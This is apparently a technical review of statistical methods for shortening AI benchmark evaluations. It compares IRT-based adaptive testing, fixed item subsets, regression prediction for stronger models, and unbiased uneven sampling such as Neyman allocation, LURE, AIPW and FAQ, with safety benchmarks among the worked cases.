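Adaptive selection reached 0.90 on five of the six benchmarks, and cut the number of items by between 80% (SimpleSafetyTests) and 99.9% (AIR-Bench). The AIR-Bench figure is a bit uncertain, because the ICML abstract by Spagliardi and colleagues gives 99.7%, which is about 17 items instead of 6.

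Most of that saving comes from AIR-Bench being very repetitive. A random subset of 38 items reached 0.93, also saving more than 99%, so adaptive selection saved at most 32 more items per model. Adaptive selection helped much more on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, where random subsets needed over 260 items to match it.

On HarmBench, adaptive selection brought no gain, and 17 random items ranked the models slightly better than 17 adaptive ones. This seems to conflict with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding that about ten adaptive items beat ten random ones on the same benchmark. However, they measured error in the score rather than the ranking, used a different judge and had more than twice as many models.

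SafetyBench is the clear failure for adaptive selection. After 3,000 items, about a quarter of the benchmark, adaptive selection had reached only 0.82, while random subsets had passed 0.90 at around 556 items, 95% fewer than the full benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues claim that adaptive selection needs at least 80% fewer items wherever 0.90 is attainable, but they exclude SafetyBench only because they define "attainable" as attainable by adaptive selection.

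The fitted item parameters were good enough for scoring, but choosing items by them caused problems. When the researchers gave random items and used the parameters to estimate ability, the correlation was 0.97. Luck is plausibly part of the problem with selection. With ten of the 29 models held out, only 19 remained to estimate two parameters for each of thousands of items, so many of the highest discriminations must be due to luck. The most discriminating items may also largely repeat one another. The parameters were not pure luck, since the IRT-based selections reached about 0.71 with 19 items, far ahead of random selection at 0.46. But the adaptive test was still no better than 0.71 at 68 items.

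With only ten models, a rank correlation of 0.90 is also compatible with many ranking errors. If a short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, every model would be in the wrong place and the correlation would still be 0.94.

More importantly, the study measured only how well the short tests recover rankings, not how far off the estimated scores are. Suppose the six items given on AIR-Bench all had a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability. Together with the prior, they would give an ability estimate with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.38. If the model passes about half of the benchmark and the typical item has a discrimination of 1, an ability error of that size shifts the predicted score by more than 9 percentage points. An evaluator can't use such a test to decide whether a model fails 5% or 15% of the time.

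Adaptive testing may also save little money. The researchers ran SafetyBench and WMDP themselves, about 12,700 multiple-choice questions per model, and paid around $100 for all 29 models. At about $3.50 per model, there is little reason to shorten the tests. Adaptive testing makes more sense when each item requires a long task or a human judge.

### Fixed subsets chosen by information

Fisher information can also pick one subset for all models. Spagliardi and colleagues compared two main ways of doing this. The total rule adds up each item's information over all the calibration models and takes the items with the highest sums. The marginal rule builds the subset one item at a time, each time adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors,

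$$\sum_m \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{j} I_j(\theta_m)}},$$

where the inner sum covers the items chosen so far plus the candidate.

The two rules choose different items when models vary in ability. Suppose each hard item gives 1.0 units of information about a strong model and 0.1 about a weak one, while each easy item gives 0.1 about the strong model and 0.8 about the weak one. The total rule picks hard items until they run out, because each gives more information overall (1.1 units against 0.9). After four hard items, the standard error is 0.50 for the strong model and 1.58 for the weak one. A fifth hard item would reduce the sum of the two standard errors by 0.22, while an easy item would reduce it by 0.67, so the marginal rule picks an easy item next.

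On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark with 51 items, the marginal rule reached 0.87 and the total rule only 0.68, well below a random subset. The total rule did not beat the marginal rule at any length in the table, and there is no obvious reason to use it.

At those lengths the adaptive test led the marginal rule by 0 to 0.05, and on longer tests the two were about equal. So most of the benefit comes from knowing which items are informative, and adjusting the selection to each model adds only a little.

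A variant of the marginal rule takes items in turn from four bands of difficulty. It did worse than the plain version on AIR-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests but better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.91 compared with 0.82. Forcing a spread of difficulty probably protects against bad parameter estimates but makes results somewhat worse when the estimates are good.

It is hard to predict on which benchmarks selection will help. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest looking at how much the items' discriminations vary, since selection should help more when a few items discriminate much better than the rest. But the discriminations varied least on SimpleSafetyTests, where selection helped a lot, and varied moderately on HarmBench, where it didn't help. They varied most on WMDP and SafetyBench, but those benchmarks had the fewest models, so noise would inflate the variation most there.

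### How few items separate the safest models

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that estimated ability distinguishes models whose raw safety scores are almost equal. Their main example is the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, where the 67 models that score above 0.95 span nearly five units of ability.

Each of those 67 models failed fewer than 50 of the 1,000 items. The failure counts alone are overwhelming evidence that a model with 43 failures differs from a model with one, so IRT isn't needed to tell them apart.

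The evidence quickly weakens as models get closer together. If two equally safe models failed six items between them, the split would be at least as uneven as five to one 22% of the time. The ability scale can make such a gap look big. Suppose all 1,000 items had a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, set so that 43 failures gives an ability of 1.19, the lowest among the 67 models. One failure would give an ability of about 3.5 and five failures about 2.9. The gap is 0.57, with a standard error of about 0.54.

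The ability estimate $\hat\theta$ can distinguish two models that fail the same number of items if they fail different ones. It depends on the answers only through the sum of $a_j x_j$, so failing a highly discriminating item lowers it more. But if only three of the 77 models fail an item, its estimated discrimination depends almost entirely on which three they are. I would not trust a ranking of the safest models that rests on a handful of such items.

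The study's own results give some reason for doubt. With 260 random items from this benchmark, ranking the held-out models by pass rate correlated at 0.96 with the full ranking, and ranking them by ability correlated at 0.91. This comparison favours the pass rate because the full ranking is also based on pass rates. A fairer test would split the benchmark in half and check whether ability or pass rate on one half better predicts failures on the other.

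### Evidence from capability tests

The adaptive procedure that Spagliardi and colleagues used is called Fluid Benchmarking. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* to track models' progress during pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. They fitted the two-parameter model to 102 language models and tested the procedure on 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six other models.

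They did check ability against something outside the test, by comparing a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that measures the same capability. With 50 items per benchmark, the two ranks differed by an average of 15.2 places for the pass rate on random items, 11.1 for ability estimated from random items, and 8.8 for the full adaptive method. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring by ability. Adaptive selection mainly made the results steadier, cutting the fluctuation between successive versions from 15.7 to 6.5 on their measure, while scoring by ability had only cut it from 19.1 to 15.7.

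This is better evidence for the ability scale than anything in the safety study, but it comes from an easier setting. A model in pretraining goes from near-random answers to competent ones, so the most informative items change completely. Finished chat models are much more alike in how they treat harmful requests, which is probably why one well-chosen fixed subset did nearly as well for them.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a similar system, ATLAS, for finished models. They calibrated it on far more data, from at least 3,400 models for each of five capability benchmarks. They added a parameter for lucky guesses, chose each item at random from the five most informative, and stopped once the standard error was low enough. Unlike the safety study, their paper reports errors in both ability and score. The table compares the strictest version of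 ATLAS with 100 random items.

| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, random | Score error, ATLAS (points) | Score error, random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

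On ARC, a science test, ATLAS more than halved the error in ability but estimated the score slightly less accurately. Its shorter tests explain some of this pattern. On TruthfulQA, its score estimate was almost as accurate with half the items, which is a good result. But test length doesn't explain the result on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, where the score error was 50% higher with 30% fewer items. A single ability probably predicts the skipped items badly there.

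Adaptive tests may estimate scores more accurately when they model several abilities instead of one. A study by She and Lin tested this on an analytics agent that answers questions about data. They used 287 runs of a 519-question benchmark for calibration and 287 later runs for testing. With 100 questions, an adaptive test based on a single ability had an average score error of 2.92 points, practically the same as random selection at 2.94. When they fitted several abilities and chose the questions that most reduced the uncertainty about all of them together, the error fell to 1.97. However, their calibration data came from earlier versions of the same agent, and evaluators of a new safety model rarely have such closely related data.

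### What it costs to give each model a different test

She and Lin got their lowest errors from the adaptive test but deployed a fixed subset because it was simpler to run. The subset's questions covered the range of difficulty evenly, and its error at 100 questions was 2.65 points.

An adaptive test can be slow because the evaluator must wait for each answer and judge it before choosing the next item. The calculation is fast, and ATLAS spent at most 76 seconds per model on selecting items. But a fixed test can send all its prompts at once, so if items are long tasks, it might finish sooner even with three times as many. Judging errors also do more damage early in the test. In the worked round, one wrong verdict on item B would move the estimate by 1.17 and could lead the evaluator to choose the wrong items, although later answers would gradually correct the estimate.

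Comparisons between models also become harder to defend. Two models tested with ATLAS shared only about 11% to 24% of their items on the five main benchmarks. An unlucky choice of items therefore no longer shifts every model's score together, so it can change the ranking, and an error in the item parameters can help one model and hurt another. Developers also can't see what changed between two versions simply by looking up the items that the old one passed and the new one failed, because the new one may not have been tested on them. The low overlap does make it harder for developers to train a model on the exact items it will face.

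Coverage is probably the most serious problem for safety testing. Choosing items to maximise information can leave a test with no questions about, say, self-harm or biological weapons. Hofmann and colleagues found that their method almost never selected mislabelled questions, because such questions discriminate poorly. But a valid item about an unusual harm can also discriminate poorly, if failing it has little to do with how a model handles other requests, and the selection rule will skip it too. Li and colleagues recommend constraints that keep a short test balanced across topics. In a safety test, these constraints would offset part of the reduction in length, since some of the required items would provide little information about overall ability.

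Adaptive testing also requires a calibrated set of items. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes stopping rules that work without one, and notes that calibrated items may not exist for new benchmarks or for safety-critical tasks that need comprehensive coverage. If a benchmark will be used on many models and rankings matter more than exact scores, a fixed subset chosen by the marginal rule gets most of the benefit with few of these complications. Adaptive testing is mainly worth the trouble when the models differ widely in ability and each item is expensive.

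## Item selections tested on models stronger than the calibration models

Evaluators choose a fixed subset of test items using older models' results, then use it on new models that are often stronger than all the older ones. Most studies of item selection split models into calibration and test sets at random, which hides this problem. When researchers calibrated on weak models and tested on strong ones, some of the most accurate methods became far less accurate than a random sample of items.

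### Three ways to choose a fixed subset

Anchor Points, which Vivek and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups items that past models answered alike. The evaluator tests a new model on the most central item in each group and weights the result by the group's size. If a group contains 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, a pass on its central item adds 30 percentage points to the estimated score. Some items are grouped together only by coincidence, and unusual models may not answer them alike. *tinyBenchmarks* found that this kind of grouping did noticeably worse on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance.

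The tinyBenchmarks method (2024) groups items by their IRT parameters instead, so that each group has similar difficulty and calls on similar abilities. It then combines two estimates of the score: the weighted result on the tested items, and an IRT estimate that fills in the untested items with their predicted chances of passing. The weighted result gets a share of

$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + v},$$

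where $v$ is its variance and $b$ is the typical error of the IRT estimate. If the weighted result has a standard error of 4 points and $b$ is 2 points, $\lambda$ is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, and the IRT estimate gets 80% of the weight. However, $b$ comes from past models. If the IRT estimate is 10 points off for a new kind of model, it still gets 80% of the weight.

The paper split models at random and also by date, calibrating on older models and testing on the most recent ones. With the date split, the average error was still about 2 points with 100 items per dataset. But the recent models in the paper's main MMLU example were all released within three weeks of each other, so this result is weak evidence about the error on models released a year later.

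*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) dropped the grouping and chose the items on which the calibration models disagree most. It measures disagreement on a multiple-choice question by taking the highest probability that any calibration model gives each option and adding these up. With four options, the sum is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and 4 if every option has a model that is certain of it. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicts the new model's full score from its answer probabilities on the chosen items.

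With 100 MMLU items, DISCO's average error was 1.07 points, compared with 3.45 for the pass rate on random items. About two thirds of the reduction came from the predictor, since applying the same predictor to random items gave an error of 1.81.

DISCO is hard to use on most refusal tests because it needs probabilities for a fixed set of answer options. It also needs many calibration models. With 30, its rank correlation on MMLU was 0.84, lower than the 0.92 for random items, which need no calibration models. It reached 0.97 with 100 calibration models, but none of the safety benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied had that many.

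### What happens when the new models are better

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tests this most directly. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had full results for at least 84 models on each benchmark and allowed 50 items per new model. In the easier test, they calibrated on a random 75% of the models and tested on the rest. In the harder test, they calibrated on the lower-scoring half and tested on the top 30%. They repeated each test 100 times. The table shows average errors in percentage points for six of the methods, not including DISCO.

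| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random items with a regression correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

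On similar models, regression cut the error of estimates from random items by more than a third. Searching 10,000 subsets for the best one reduced it only slightly more, so most of the benefit came from the regression rather than the choice of items.

On stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Running more items didn't fix this, because extra items reduce sampling error but don't correct a rule learned from weak models. With 200 items, the plain average was off by 2 points and the regression by 11.

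tinyBenchmarks lost its advantage but did not collapse. This is probably because part of its estimate comes directly from the new model's results, and because IRT allows an ability higher than any past model's. The short safety tests of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues end with a regression too. It has only two inputs, so it may hold up better than one with 50 separate item weights, but their random splits can't show this.

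Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a random sample twice as large, even when the new models are similar to the old ones. Their own averages don't support this. A plain average of 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points, while regression with 50 items had an error of 2.9, so regression can halve the number of items needed for similar models.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, ran a similar test on seven benchmarks with 30 calibration models and a tenth of the items. Their method picks items that are informative about the full score but overlap little with one another, then fits a regression that also uses pairs of items. With calibration models from the whole range of scores, its RMSE was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for random items. When they calibrated on the bottom half of models and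 tested on the top 30%, its RMSE rose to 11.4, compared with 3.8 for random items. The rank correlation also fell from 0.95 to 0.65.

The problem occurs even without a large gap in performance between the calibration models and the new ones. When Bowyer and colleagues calibrated on the bottom 70% of models and tested on the top 30%, the error was still 8.6 points. Leaving a whole family of models out of calibration raised the error much less, and their method generally remained the best. A new model from an unfamiliar developer is therefore less of a problem than one that scores outside the range of the calibration models.

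### How the estimate is pulled towards past models

In an invented example, a benchmark has 60 ordinary harmful requests and 40 hard attacks, and a model passes an item by refusing. Three past models failed all the hard attacks. The evaluator draws ten items at random and gets eight ordinary requests and two hard attacks.

| Model | Ordinary items passed (of 60) | Hard items passed (of 40) | True score | Pass rate on the ten items | Regression estimate |
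|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past model A | 15 | 0 | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Past model B | 30 | 0 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Past model C | 45 | 0 | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| New model | 60 | 20 | 80% | 90% | 60% |

The draw has too few hard attacks, so the raw pass rates are too high. The regression corrects this by adding 7.5 points for each ordinary request a model refuses, which gives the exact score for all three past models. It gives the hard attacks no weight because every past model failed them, so their results could not help predict the score.

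The new model refuses all eight ordinary requests and one of the two hard attacks. Its estimate is 8 × 7.5 = 60%, which is 20 points too low. Even if it had refused both hard attacks, the estimate would have been the same.

The opposite error can also happen, and it is more dangerous because overrating the safety of an unsafe model could lead to its release, while underrating a safe one may only lead to some extra testing. If a new model complies with requests that every past model refused, those failures don't affect the regression's estimate. Bowyer and colleagues saw errors in both directions, with estimates too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest.

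To measure how closely a new model follows the old pattern, Zhang and colleagues compared its passes and failures with each calibration model's and averaged

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the two models get the same result and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If one model passes 80% of items and the other 60%, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If they actually agree on 78% of items, the similarity is 0.22/0.44 = 0.5.

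Nearly all the methods, except the plain average of random items, had larger errors on models less similar to the calibration models. For random items plus regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. An evaluator could calculate a new model's similarity on the short test's own items and distrust the estimate if the similarity is unusually low. This check would be rough, since 50 items give a noisy measure of similarity and the correlations aren't strong.

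### Safety items that track capability

On some safety benchmarks, a new model can score outside the calibration models' range just by reasoning better. One example is WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge on which models score well by refusing or by not knowing the answer. In BenchMIRT, Ai2's analysis of safety and reasoning benchmarks, WMDP scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, which therefore accounts for 79% of their variation. Their correlation with the safety dimension had an absolute value of only 0.21.

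Methods that choose items to predict the total score pick items that reflect whatever makes that score vary. If models differ mainly in reasoning, the best predictors will be items that separate good reasoners from bad ones. One question from BBQ, the social bias test whose scores mostly track reasoning, describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model has to keep track of who is who and avoid assumptions about age. Scores on a short test made of such questions would rise as models got better at reasoning, even if their biases stayed the same.

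The selected questions can also miss a real change in safety. Suppose past models that scored higher on dangerous biology knowledge also scored higher on dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and the method kept mostly cybersecurity questions because they best predicted the total score. If a developer then removes the biology knowledge from a new model, its score on the short test will barely change.

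The problem is smaller for tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. HarmBench had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with the safety dimension, compared with 0.32 for reasoning. However, its requests for copyrighted text differed from the rest, as Stewart and colleagues had also found. WildJailbreak, another refusal test, has 250 harmless prompts among its 2,250 items, and results on these prompts correlate more with reasoning than with safety.

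Ai2 tries to avoid this by choosing items for what they reveal about the intended ability instead of the total score. Keeping 10% of the items generally gave nearly the same results for the models' abilities as the full set. However, all 100 models in the analysis came out by March 2025, almost 18 months before Ai2 published it in September 2026. Ai2 acknowledges that the analysis doesn't cover newer generations, so nobody yet knows whether the selected items would work for them.

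### Recalibration, full runs and corrections

Rubinstein and colleagues argue that a wide gap between old and new models is unrealistic, because early versions of a new model are often worse than the best existing ones and occasional full evaluations can keep the calibration set up to date. When they calibrated DISCO on models published before 13 January 2024 and tested it on later ones, its rank correlation on MMLU was 0.987, practically the same as with a random split. When the new models were the top 10% by score, its rank correlation was still 0.98, compared with 0.90 for random items. The advantage nearly disappeared (0.89 against 0.87) only when they calibrated on the bottom half and tested on the top 30%.

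But these comparisons measure only the ranking. A random forest averages the calibration models' scores, so it can't predict a score above the highest of them. In the last test, the weakest new model scored 8.2 points higher than the strongest calibration model. If DISCO used its usual random forest in that test, every estimate must have been at least 8.2 points too low.

Their argument is less convincing for evaluating the safety of a new frontier model than for tracking versions of a model during training, because a new frontier model is the most likely to fall outside the calibration models' range. Tracking is also the main use that Bowyer and colleagues have in mind.

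The *tinyBenchmarks* paper recommends regularly updating the items and their parameters with results from newer models. Each added model needs a full run, which on MMLU takes 8.5 hours on one H100 processor for a model with 32 billion parameters, according to Rubinstein and colleagues. Calibrating on 385 such models would take about 3,284 hours, and the time saved on later evaluations would offset this after 389 of them. Using public results can greatly reduce the computation needed for calibration. Adding 20 models to the eight-benchmark safety suite of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would require generating and judging about 105,000 answers.

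Changing the items also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, because models that took only the earlier short test would have to take the new one. Recalibration can't help with the first model of a new kind, because no similar model has taken the full test yet.

Evaluators can instead run the full test on some of the new models to check the short one. With a 5,000-item benchmark and a 100-item subset, testing ten models takes 1,000 answers instead of 50,000, a 98% reduction. Running one of the ten in full raises the total to 5,900, which is still an 88% reduction. It makes sense to use the full run on the model that looks least like its predecessors.

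Zhang and colleagues recommend a regression correction called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It uses a random sample of items, which keeps the estimate approximately right on average for any model, as the reweighted samples in active testing do. It fits the regression to the new model's own answers and uses past models' results only to tell the items apart. In the invented example, suppose the regression predicts a pass on every ordinary request and on half of the hard attacks. That gives 60 + 20 = 80 passes, so the correction lowers the raw 90% to the true 80%. If the new model had happened to refuse both hard attacks in the sample, the estimate would have been 100%.

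On stronger models, this correction slightly beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It lowered the error by about 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. Bowyer and colleagues also found a small improvement, within the margin of error. The correction takes little computation, but it needs past models' results on every item. An evaluator without those results could get about the same accuracy by running 65 random items instead of 50.

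## Sampling items unevenly while keeping the estimate unbiased

A random sample stays reliable on unfamiliar models, but most of its items may have results the evaluator could have guessed. Evaluators can instead sample items with uncertain results more often, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. How much this helps depends on how well they predicted which items were uncertain.

### Why the raw average misleads

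Suppose a benchmark has 900 plain requests and 100 hard attacks. The target model fails 1% of the plain requests and half of the attacks, which makes 9 + 50 = 59 failures and a true failure rate of 5.9%. The evaluator can test only 100 items, so it draws 36 attacks and 64 plain requests at random, favoring the attacks because their results vary most.

On average, this sample contains 18 failures on attacks and 0.64 on plain requests, so the raw failure rate is 18.6%. That is three times the true rate, and a larger sample with the same mix would overestimate it just as much.

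Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias. If $\pi_j$ is the probability that item $j$ ends up in the sample $S$, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in S} \frac{y_j}{\pi_j}.$$

Item $j$ is sampled with probability $\pi_j$ and counts $1/\pi_j$ times when it is sampled, so on average it contributes $y_j$, as it would in the full test. In the example, each tested plain request counts as 900/64, or about 14, items, and each tested attack counts as 100/36, or about 2.8. On average, the weighted failures total 9 from plain requests plus 50 from attacks, or 59 out of 1,000, which equals the true rate of 5.9%.

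This works only if every item that the model might fail has some chance of being selected. An adaptive test that always picks the most informative item next gives the other items no chance, so it has to predict their results, because weighting cannot make up for missing data.

### How to divide the budget

When the evaluator draws items at random within each group, the standard error of the weighted estimate is

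$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{\sigma_h^2}{m_h}}, \qquad \sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

where group $h$ has $N_h$ items and a failure rate of $p_h$, and the evaluator tests $m_h$ of them. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that this error is smallest when $m_h$ is proportional to $N_h \sigma_h$. For the plain requests that product is 900 × 0.0995 = 89.5, and for the attacks it is 100 × 0.5 = 50. A budget of 100 therefore splits into about 64 and 36.

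The table compares this split with others. The last column shows what happens if the target model instead fails 20% of the plain requests and only 2% of the attacks.

| How the evaluator draws 100 items | Plain requests | Attacks | Standard error at rates of 1% and 50% (points) | Standard error at rates of 20% and 2% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole benchmark | varies | varies | 2.4 | 3.9 |
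| In proportion to group size | 90 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Neyman allocation for 1% and 50% | 64 | 36 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| In proportion to expected failures | 15 | 85 | 2.4 | 9.3 |

These figures leave out the correction for the benchmark's finite size. At the original rates, the correction would lower the first three errors to 2.2, 1.8 and 1.3. A random sample at the original rates would need nearly three times as many items to match Neyman allocation.

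Neyman's rule requires the evaluator to guess the failure rates beforehand. A moderately wrong guess does little harm, since even an equal split raises the error only from 1.4 to 1.5 points. But a badly wrong guess can eliminate the gain. If the evaluator believes the model fails only 0.01% of plain requests, the rule gives the 15/85 split, which is no better than random sampling.

The old Neyman allocation can also do worse than random sampling on a new model. Suppose the developer fixed the known attacks but in doing so weakened the model's refusals of plain requests, as in the last column. The old allocation then has an error of 4.5 points, compared with 3.9 for a random sample. Dividing the budget in proportion to group size is safer because it does about as well as random sampling even when the groups turn out to be useless.

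### Active testing and the LURE weights

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applies uneven sampling to single items. Its method estimates the average loss (a measure of error) of image classifiers and other models when correct labels for the test data are expensive. A surrogate model, trained separately from the target model, predicts the correct label for each untested item. The evaluator uses these predictions to estimate the target model's expected loss on every item, draws one item with probability proportional to that loss, and obtains its label. The evaluator can update the surrogate with the new label before the next draw.

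The weights have to allow for probabilities that change after every draw and for a pool that shrinks. Kossen and colleagues used an existing formula called LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. If the evaluator draws $M$ of $N$ items, and draw $m$ picks item $i_m$ with probability $q(i_m)$ and finds a loss of $\ell_m$, then

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, \ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

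Here $r_m$ is the item's probability divided by its probability under uniform sampling. Since $N-m+1$ items are left at draw $m$, it equals $(N-m+1)\,q(i_m)$. If the remaining items are always equally likely, the bracket is zero and every weight is 1, so the estimate is the plain average. With 100 draws from 1,000 items, an item with twice the uniform probability gets a weight between 0.50 and 0.55, depending on when it is drawn. An item with a fifth of the uniform probability gets a weight between 4.6 and 5. If the evaluator draws the whole benchmark, every weight is 1 and the estimate equals the full score.

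Very small sampling probabilities can badly distort the estimate. If the surrogate gives an item a thousandth of the uniform probability and the model fails it, the item's weight is about 1,000, and that failure alone puts the estimated failure rate near 1,000%. Kossen and colleagues therefore keep every probability above about 0.2 times the uniform one, which limits the weights to about 5. The estimate stays unbiased because the weights use the adjusted probabilities.

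In theory, uneven sampling could give the exact score from one item if the evaluator already knew which items the model fails, though the test would then be unnecessary. If the evaluator drew only from the 59 failures in the example, each with probability 1/59, the first draw would have a weight of 59/1,000 and the estimate would be exactly 5.9%. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this experimentally by sampling in proportion to the true losses.

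If the same rule uses only expected losses, it can be useless for yes-or-no results. It gives the 15/85 split in the last row of the table, which has the same standard error as random sampling. The rule works better when losses are continuous and the surrogate can predict them closely.

For image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two of the simpler datasets, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. For one classifier, choosing items by the target model's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling, because the model was overconfident about its mistakes. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, which is quite a different kind of model and needs less compute.

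These savings may overstate the method's reliability, because the researchers compared median squared errors across runs, and rare large errors barely affect a median. With the 15/85 split, 86% of samples contain no failure on a plain request, and the estimate is then typically about 1 point too low. In the other 14%, each such failure adds 6 points to the estimate. The median error is about 1 point, compared with 1.9 for a random sample, although both methods have the same standard error. Kossen and colleagues also showed a lower standard deviation, but only on small synthetic datasets.

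### Versions for language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a surrogate that needs much less compute: a language model given a few labelled examples in its prompt and not updated afterwards. They tested this on four text-classification datasets with up to 400 labels, using the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as both surrogates and targets. Active testing lowered the squared error by 32% in the median setting, so 100 chosen items gave about the same error as 147 random ones. The small model worked well as a surrogate for the large one. This study also measured median errors across runs.

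On a safety benchmark, running the model and judging its answers usually takes more resources than obtaining labels. Berrada and colleagues tested a similar case, in which they already had every label and wanted to run the target model on as few items as possible. Active testing beat random sampling on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

The method failed in one setting, when the large model served as both surrogate and target on a set of sentences from film reviews. The researchers traced the failure to wrong labels, which they found on 67% of the 136 items with the highest losses. The surrogate was presumably confident about these items, so the method seldom drew them and gave them large weights when it did. Removing all 136 solved the problem.

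A faulty judge could cause the same problem on a safety benchmark. With the 15/85 split, if the judge wrongly flagged a single safe answer to a plain request, the estimated failure rate would rise by 6 points.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that LURE lost its advantage when models wrote out their answers in full. They tried two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty on four benchmarks with 100 items each, and neither beat random sampling on any benchmark. They attribute this to items about which the surrogate is confident but the target model is not, since these are unlikely to be sampled and get large weights when they are. They also used mean squared error, which fully counts the resulting estimation errors.

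Their own method returns to groups. The surrogate answers every question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions with ten equivalent answers form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size, ordered by disagreement. Each group then gets a number of tests proportional to

$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of the surrogate's answers that match its most common answer. This share stands in for the unknown pass rate of the target model.

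The constant 0.75 strongly limits how unevenly the rule samples. The square root is never more than 0.5, so an item in the most uncertain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be sampled as one in the most certain group. With the true failure rates of the two-group example, the rule would test 86 plain requests and 14 attacks, for a standard error of 1.6 points. This loses more than half of Neyman allocation's gain over a proportional split. However, in the case where the old Neyman allocation had an error of 4.5 points, the rule's error would be only 3.9.

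Liu and colleagues' method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same error, and 22.9% fewer on average. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of the MMLU knowledge test, 144 labels gave an estimate as accurate as 200 randomly sampled ones. Small differences in their comparisons are probably noise, because at 100 labels on MMLU-Redux their method had a lower error than the allocation based on the target model's true results, which should be the best possible for the same groups.

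The method also requires a lot of extra computation. Saving 56 labels on MMLU-Redux takes 30,000 surrogate answers, ten for each of its 3,000 questions. This is reasonable when experts have to write the labels, but hardly when a language model judges the answers. Other systems use a model's hidden states to guide the sampling. On an established safety benchmark, evaluators could form the groups from past models' results without running anything new.

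Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, do use past results. Their method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), fits a model much like IRT with several abilities and predicts the chance $\hat p_j$ that the target model passes each item. Each draw of an item $I$, with result $z_I$ (1 for a pass), then gives an estimate of the pass rate:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j + \frac{z_I - \hat p_I}{N\,q(I)}.$$

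The first term is the predicted score for the whole benchmark. The second term corrects that prediction, and its average over all possible draws equals the gap between the true score and the prediction. The sum is therefore right on average even if the predictions are poor. AIPW uses the same kind of correction with a random sample, and FAQ adds uneven sampling.

FAQ averages these estimates over all the draws. Early on, it favours items that reveal the most about the target model's abilities. Later, it samples items in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}$, which is Neyman's rule applied to single items. By default, it also spreads 5% of the probability evenly across items, so each item always has at least a twentieth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling.

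Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on results for 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using the older half as history and the newer half as targets. Splitting the models by age gives much better evidence about new models than a random split. With about 240 to 3,000 items, FAQ was as precise as uniform sampling with 4 to 5 times as many items, and as precise as the best competing method with 1.8 to 2.4 times as many. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, including for the newest models.

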